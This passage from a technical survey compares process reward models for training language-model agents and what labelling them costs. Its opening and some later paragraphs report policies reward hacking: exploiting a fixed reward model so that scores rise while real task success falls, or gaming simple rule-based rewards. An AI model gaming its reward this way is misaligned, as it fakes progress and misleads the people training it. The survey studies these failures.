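The evidence of reward hacking is clearer. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 82% to 70% after step 400, while the PRM's reward kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. All their scores rose together, so the decline was visible only in the policy's success rate in the game.

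Replacing cross-entropy with a loss on pairs of actions made little difference. Both actions in a pair had to follow the same history, and few histories occurred more than once. Many of the cross-entropy labels must therefore come from a single rollout, which makes them about as noisy as IPVRM's.

### iStar: one score for each turn

AgentPRM keeps its PRM fixed within each round. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, update theirs at every training step. Their method, iStar, uses an implicit PRM like PRIME's, but gives each turn a single score:

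r(a_t) = β ln( π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history) )

Here π_φ is the PRM and π_old is the policy that produced the current rollouts. An action's score is positive if the PRM assigns it a higher probability than π_old does. As the policy learns to take that action more often, the score shrinks.

The PRM trains on pairs of rollouts for the same task, one successful and one not. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the sums of their turn scores, the loss is

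L = −ln σ(R⁺ − R⁻)

Suppose a rollout that buys the right notebook totals 0.4 and one that buys the wrong notebook totals −0.6. The difference is 1, so the loss is 0.313. Totals of 1.4 and 0.4 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference.

Liu and colleagues chose this loss because they consider cross-entropy suitable only for right-or-wrong outcomes. That view is too strict, since AgentPRM uses cross-entropy with fractions. Comparisons suit outcomes that are easier to rank than to score, but even for social conversations, which were scored from 0 to 10, Liu and colleagues first split the rollouts into those above 6 and the rest.

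The policy's advantage for a turn is the sum of two standardised numbers, one for the rollout's outcome and one for the turn's own score. Unlike PRIME, iStar doesn't add the scores of later steps, so high scores on later turns can't raise the credit of an earlier one.

The purpose of scoring whole turns is to reduce noise. An agent's rollout can contain thousands of tokens, but the environment responds only to complete actions. In tutoring experiments, Wang and colleagues showed that turn scores settle sooner than token scores. They also tested a safeguard against inflated scores, using the turn scores only to divide the outcome reward among the turns. A conversation with an outcome of 0 then gets no reward, however highly the PRM scores it.

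The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists the lack of an explicit reward model as iStar's main advantage. But iStar still requires training a second language model alongside the policy, and Liu and colleagues list the extra memory this uses as a limitation.

### WebShop, VisualSokoban and PRIME's plateau

Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on two main tasks. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that matches an instruction, and the score gives partial credit for near matches. In VisualSokoban, the agent sees a picture of a small room and has to push boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

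| Training | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 47.3 | 14.1% |
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 77.4% | 87.6 | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | 91.3 | Not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 91.2 | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 93.6 | 91.7% |

GiGPO compares the actions that different rollouts took from the same state, without training a PRM. iStar's success rate on WebShop was 2.4 points higher than GiGPO's, but this could be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 points for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO. iStar's lead on VisualSokoban is more convincing.

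PRIME did better on WebShop than outcome rewards alone. It learned about as fast as iStar at first, but then stagnated and fluctuated sharply. The table doesn't show some of this instability because it reports each run's best validation result. Liu and colleagues blame PRIME's token scores, but PRIME also differs from iStar in its loss, its reference model and how it adds up rewards.

An ablation separates some of these differences, though each result comes from only one seed.

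| Version | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 76.6% | 84.2 | 85.9% |
| iStar with token scores | 82.0% | 90.0 | 89.1% |
| iStar with turn scores added to the outcome reward | 81.3% | 90.7 | 88.3% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 94.7 | 93.0% |

With token scores, iStar does about as well as PRIME on WebShop, which supports the explanation that the size of the scored unit matters more than the loss. Full iStar's lead is probably smaller than 7.1 points, though, because its score of 89.1% is well above its three-seed average of 86.5%. Standardising the turn scores separately from the outcome seems to matter as much as scoring whole turns.

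VisualSokoban also has its own step rewards, such as a point for pushing a box onto a target. Training with these rewards reached only 87.5%, again with one seed. They reflect only a move's immediate effect, so pushing a box into a corner usually brings no larger penalty than any other move.

The largest gains on the social conversations are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. None of the iStar experiments includes a PRM that stopped updating partway through, so they don't measure how much the updates contribute.

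### When the environment is random

The theoretical justification for implicit rewards assumes that the policy writes everything itself. Let π* be the policy that earns the most reward under the usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. In a task without random replies, the log ratios between π* and the reference, multiplied by β, add up to the reward minus a constant for the problem.

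Oh and colleagues show why this fails for agents. The reward for one action is

r(s_t, a_t) = β ln( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) + V(s_t) − E[V(s_{t+1})]

V(s) is the value of a state under π*, and E is the average over the environment's possible replies. Without randomness, the value subtracted at one turn is exactly the value added at the next. Everything cancels except the starting value V(s_0). With random replies, the formula subtracts the average next value but adds the actual one, so the total reward becomes

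Σ β ln( π* / π_ref ) + V(s_0) + Σ ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] )

The last sum measures luck. Suppose a shop sells one kind of notebook, which is in stock half the time, and the agent's only action is to order it. Both models give that action a probability of 1, so its log ratio is 0 whether or not the notebook arrives. The starting value is 0.5, and luck adds or subtracts 0.5 to give the reward of 1 or 0.

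The log ratio still has an exact meaning, the optimal advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of the state where it is taken. This is arguably a better training signal than the reward, because it doesn't give the agent credit for luck.

But this applies only to the ideal policy π*, and iStar's PRM learns from outcomes that depend partly on luck. If the notebook is out of stock and the agent sensibly returns to the search page, that turn will appear mostly in failed rollouts, and the PRM may learn to score it low. Liu and colleagues prove that their loss compares sums of turn scores, but they don't prove that each score equals the action's true advantage.

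Oh and colleagues tested the log ratio on two puzzles by using it to choose one of 128 rollouts from each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, which has no randomness, it chose a successful rollout every time when they used the true reference model. In FrozenLake, where the intended move happens only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but fell far short of perfect selection. The formula predicts this, since the log ratios leave out the luck that decides many of the games. The experiment did not test the log ratio in training.

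### DM-PRM: asking about each step

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) uses an existing model instead of training a PRM. Its method, DM-PRM, sends each rollout to Jev 1.13, a closed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The question for each turn is whether it made progress. DM-PRM standardises the probabilities within a group of rollouts and adds them to the policy's advantages.

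Unlike iStar, DM-PRM can learn about a task even when every rollout fails. Every rollout failed for 9 of the 16 tasks in the first ALFWorld iteration and 14 of 16 on WebShop. The table shows success rates without and with DM-PRM for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. GraphGPO, like GiGPO, compares rollouts through the states they visit.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
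|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

Most of these figures are averages over three runs, but GRPO had only two on WebShop and GraphGPO only one on ALFWorld. The WebShop results are also weaker evidence because about 91% of the test goals occurred in training. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, in one run of each method. Fan and colleagues did not compare DM-PRM with iStar, and the two methods' WebShop results come from different setups.

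The answers also needed adjusting before they worked as rewards. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so on WebShop the average score was 0.08 for buying and 0.46 for searching. In a pilot run that compared every step with the group average, the agent learned to avoid buying, and the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 in three iterations. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches, fixed this.

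Replacing Jev's answers with a simple rule produced worse results than GRPO alone. The rule rewarded any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step, and the agent responded by looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 iterations, it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with Jev's answers. Each result comes from one run.

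Jev is also a fixed scorer, but the policy did not learn to exploit it in this way. One likely reason is that each request includes the rollout's outcome, which gives Jev new information about the policy's current behaviour without retraining. The policy also kept receiving outcome rewards directly, and the question includes an instruction not to count repeated or useless moves as progress. However, Fan and colleagues checked for high-scoring failures only in the first 25 of 150 iterations of one ALFWorld run, and a policy much larger than 1.5 billion parameters might learn to exploit weaknesses that this one did not.

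## What relabelling costs and where it is affordable

How often a developer can retrain a PRM depends largely on how long new labels take to produce. PRIME gets its labels from an answer check that takes almost no time, while an expert may need more than an hour to mark one long proof.

### The budget for one update

In one PRIME update, the policy writes 4 solutions to each of 256 problems, which gives 1,024 rollouts with one outcome label each. If every solution has ten steps, labelling each step takes 10,240 labels. At that rate, PRM800K's 800,000 human labels would last about 78 updates, and PRIME's main run of 592 updates would need about 6 million. Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations per step would need 81,920 continuations per update.

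Ten steps is a realistic figure, since PRM800K's labellers marked about 10.7 steps per solution. The calculation also assumes that every rollout is labelled and each step gets only one label. If PRIME's filter removed half the problems before the PRM update, the update would need 5,120 step labels, but the filter would still need all 1,024 outcome labels.

Longer solutions raise every total except the number of outcome labels:

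| | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels per update | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Step labels per update | 10,240 | 30,720 | 102,400 |
| Updates that 800,000 step labels cover | 78 | 26 | 7 |
| Step labels for 592 updates | 6.1 million | 18.2 million | 60.6 million |
| Monte Carlo continuations per update | 81,920 | 245,760 | 819,200 |
| Continuation text, as a multiple of the rollouts' own text | 36 | 116 | 396 |

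The last row assumes that all steps are equally long. A continuation from an early step is almost a whole solution and one from a late step is short, so eight continuations from each of n steps add as much text as 4(n − 1) full solutions. The generated text therefore grows with the square of a solution's length.

Outcome labels have another advantage when the problems come with answers, because one stored answer is enough to mark every rollout for its problem. Cui and colleagues trained on 150,000 problems with four samples each, so 150,000 answers produced 600,000 outcome labels, and 16 samples per problem would have required no more answers. Each new solution needs its own step labels, however, because it has its own steps.

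A developer could also label only a sample of the rollouts. Spreading 800,000 labels over 592 updates gives about 1,350 per update, enough for 135 solutions, or 13% of the rollouts. No one has tested whether labelling such a small share would keep a PRM accurate.

### Prices, hours and waiting

General annotators are fairly cheap. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) aimed to pay crowd workers 10 dollars an hour in 2023, and the platform charged 40% on top. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching images and text, paid annotators a base rate of 7 dollars an hour to work on questions in their own academic subjects. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid students about 18.30 euros an hour to annotate documents.

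None of these people marked steps of reasoning, so the figures give an hourly wage but not the price of a step label. Suppose a crowd worker needs 30 seconds to label one step of a problem like Maya's. At $14 an hour, including the platform's fee, each label costs about 12 cents. One update then costs about $1,200, and 592 updates cost about $700,000. The 30 seconds is a guess, and the cost rises in proportion to it.

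Experts take far longer to label steps in hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Of these annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Although they could consult official solutions and use software, a solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The longest took up to four hours. The work took more than 500 hours in total, or about 16 minutes per step. Even at the crowd workers' rate of 14 dollars an hour, a step would cost nearly 4 dollars, and mathematicians normally earn more than 14 dollars an hour.

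At this pace, one PRIME-sized update would take about 2,600 hours. The same 52 people would each have to work 50 hours before the PRM could learn from a single batch.

In some annotation projects, people also correct the steps they mark as wrong. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,731 step labels on 485 tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. When a step was wrong, the annotator rewrote it and the model continued from the corrected version. This makes later steps easier to judge because they don't build on an error. But a person wrote part of the corrected history, so it is no longer a true sample of what the policy writes.

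People labelled the test data, but GPT-4o labelled the 10,342 training solutions. The PRM trained on them picked a correct answer from a fine-tuned model's solutions 60.3% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than an ORM. That lead depends on ranking each solution by its highest step score. With the lowest score, the average or the product, the same PRM picked a correct answer only 23% to 26% of the time, far below the ORM. Nath and colleagues compared these ranking rules on the test tasks themselves.

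Waiting for labels may be a bigger obstacle than paying for them. The crowd workers of 2023 finished each batch within a day of its posting. If training paused for a day at every update, 592 updates would take more than a year and a half. Computing them takes less than five days at the 680 seconds per step that Cui and colleagues measured.

Training could continue while the labellers work, but the policy would go through 127 updates a day. The labels would still be true, since they mark correctness, but they might describe mistakes the policy no longer makes, and they would not cover anything it had since learned to exploit.

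### ActPRM: paying only for uncertain solutions

One way to save labels is to skip solutions that the PRM can already judge. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* does this with ActPRM, a PRM that has many small output layers, or *heads*, on one shared language model. Each head makes its own prediction for every step. The loss is

L = (1/n) Σ ( BCE_i + λ‖φ_i − φ_i,start‖ ), summed over the n heads

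BCE_i is the binary cross-entropy of head i, averaged over the steps of a solution. The second term penalises the distance between the head's parameters φ_i and their random starting values. Without it, the heads might all converge on the same predictions, which would make their disagreement uninformative. Performance stopped improving at about 32 heads.

A step counts as uncertain if the heads' average prediction lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation of their predictions exceeds 0.005. ActPRM sends a solution for labelling if any step up to the first predicted error is uncertain. For example, if the heads give Maya's subtraction, 50 − 22 = 38, an average of 0.60, ActPRM sends the solution to the labeller. If the heads agree on 0.02, the solution isn't sent, because the PRM already classifies the step as wrong.

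On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM performed as well with half the labels as it did with all of them. It then selected 563,030 of a further 1.06 million solutions for labelling. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 74.3 for the earlier UniversalPRM and 73.5 for Qwen's PRM, both the same size. ActPRM's labels cost about 20% as much as UniversalPRM's and about 6% as much as Qwen's.

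Most of that saving came from differences in the amount of data and in the labelling method. The selection removed only 47% of the solutions, and labelling the full pool would still have used about 38% of UniversalPRM's budget and 11% of Qwen's. These budgets count tokens generated by language models, not human hours. ActPRM's labeller was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scores 81.6 on ProcessBench.

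The selection also misses errors that all the heads confidently accept, which matters for reinforcement learning. If they all give the false subtraction 0.98, ActPRM skips the solution. Lightman and colleagues' convincing wrong answers were errors of this kind. A policy that exploits a PRM is likely to produce more of them, and it may fool all the heads together, as happened with Choudhury's several PRMs. Combining the uncertainty test with an answer check would cover both these errors and the ones the heads are unsure about.

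This problem has not arisen for ActPRM in practice, because ActPRM leaves online updating and reinforcement learning to future work. The amount of labelling looks manageable. The published budgets imply very roughly 1,700 tokens per labelled solution, so labelling half of PRIME's 1,024 rollouts would take under a million tokens per update.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) obtains labels during reinforcement learning, but these are correct answers for the policy's reward, not step labels for a PRM. It obtains them for 20% of the problems. For each of the others, it either treats the policy's most common answer as correct or drops the problem.

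The method spends its labelling budget where a correction would change the advantages most. Suppose three of four rollouts for Maya's problem end in 38 and one ends in 28, the correct answer. Replacing the majority answer with the correct one reverses the sign of all four advantages, and the distance between the old and new sets is 4. If the fourth rollout had ended in 40, no rollout would be right, so all the true advantages would be 0 and the distance would be 2. The method has to predict this distance before it requests the true answer, using two small classifiers that it retrains as answers arrive. It outperformed training on majority answers alone across several models, on both mathematics and logic.

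### Step judgements from outcome labels

Cheaper still is to do without step labels, as Sun and colleagues do in FreePRM by copying outcomes to steps. The "uncertain" category softens the false labels that result, such as the 0 for the notebook line in Maya's failed solution. The loss for a step labelled 0 is

−ln( p_wrong + b × p_uncertain )

where b is 1 with probability p_uncertain and otherwise 0. Suppose the PRM gives the notebook line 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for uncertain. The loss is 2.303 when b is 0 but only 0.916 when b is 1, so a doubtful label pushes less hard. If b were always 1, the PRM could escape every penalty by calling every step uncertain. The last step, which is the most closely tied to the outcome, has no such option.

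With 20% of the data, adding the uncertain category raised the ProcessBench score by 5.8 points, and tripling the weight of the last step raised it another 14.8, to 49.1. Doubling the data lowered the score to 41.7, but the full set scored highest, so more labels did not reliably improve the score. On the two hardest parts of the benchmark, the final model located only about 27% of the errors.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, get much better results with a model that reasons in writing. In their method, TIPS, a language model examines a solution, marks each step and then judges the final answer. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 if that final judgement is right and 0 if not. The step marks get no reward of their own, but a model that spots the false subtraction is more likely to reject 38, so training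 also reinforces careful checking.

Fan and colleagues support this with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the step labels:

information ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons. H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, where e is the model's final error rate. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If these three quantities are 1, 0.47 (an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. The model may still print incorrect marks.

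The table compares PRMs by the labels they learned from.

| PRM | Source of training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 28.9 |
| Implicit PRM, 4 billion | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| FreePRM, 7 billion | Outcomes copied to steps | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| SCAN, 4 billion | Corrected Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
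| ActPRM, 7 billion | Language-model judge | 75.0 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | Monte Carlo and a judge | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4 billion | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

These models differ in more than their labels. The model TIPS starts from is newer and scored 60.3 before any training, already more than the PRM trained on PRM800K. Test procedures also vary: EurusPRM's second version scores 31.3 in Sun and colleagues' comparison and 46.6 in Fan and colleagues'. But TIPS and the implicit PRM in the table come from closely related models, so explicit reasoning probably accounts for much of the gap between them. When Fan and colleagues made a model give its marks without reasoning first, training raised its score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

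TIPS can fail when the model learns a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct steadily improved at judging outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Gains were also smaller on agent tasks, which can fail because of something the agent never did. On a benchmark of agents' first errors, the best model improved from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Training barely improved the TIPS model's ability to choose among eight solutions. It picked a correct answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model without training. Nobody has yet shown that TIPS works as a reward while a policy trains against it. Using it that way would also shift computation from labelling to scoring. The non-thinking version generates about 1,800 tokens per judgement, so scoring 1,024 rollouts would take about 1.8 million tokens, whereas a conventional PRM only has to process the rollouts.

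### Which tasks can afford which schedule

Online updating is best suited to problems with exact answers and programs with unit tests, because labelling new rollouts takes almost no effort. PRIME's comparison of fixed and updated versions of EurusPRM shows that the updates help. Online updating also suits agents whose environment reports success, as in iStar, although each rollout takes longer. The extra work may not be worthwhile for every model, as PRIME's results on Llama suggest. New labels also can't correct for a bug that the test suite misses.

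Formal proof checkers need nearly as little compute, and they can mark steps as well as whole proofs. This makes online updating feasible, but the evidence supports only training a PRM once, as *LeanPRM* did. Labelling prose this way also requires translating it into Lean, and a bad translation can produce a bad label. A policy that writes its proofs in Lean avoids this problem, but the checker can then supply the reward directly, so a PRM adds less.

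Experts label informal proofs too slowly for online updating. *DeepSeekMath-V2* is the main precedent for retraining in rounds instead, though it didn't measure how much the retraining contributed. If each problem has a marking scheme, a fixed grader like the one in *QED-Nano* is cheaper.

*Hard2Verify* suggests keeping some experts involved even after a model takes over the labelling. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task with *Hard2Verify*'s solutions. GPT-5, the best judge that Pandit and colleagues tested in 2025, accepted 94% of the correct steps but also 21% of the wrong ones. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. Newer models are probably better judges, but the policies they judge have improved too. Asking a model repeatedly may not help. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements from one model was no better than a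 single judgement, while letting it reason for longer helped a lot.

In medicine and law, the schedule has to be inferred from these other fields. Exam questions with one accepted answer can use online updating, though a right answer may still come from bad reasoning. An open-ended diagnosis or legal opinion is closer to an informal proof, except that experts may disagree about it. If a doctor needed 15 minutes per answer, a PRIME-sized update would take 256 hours, so a fixed PRM or a few rounds of expert labels is the realistic choice. Real outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a court's ruling, are seldom a good substitute because they may take months and depend partly on luck.
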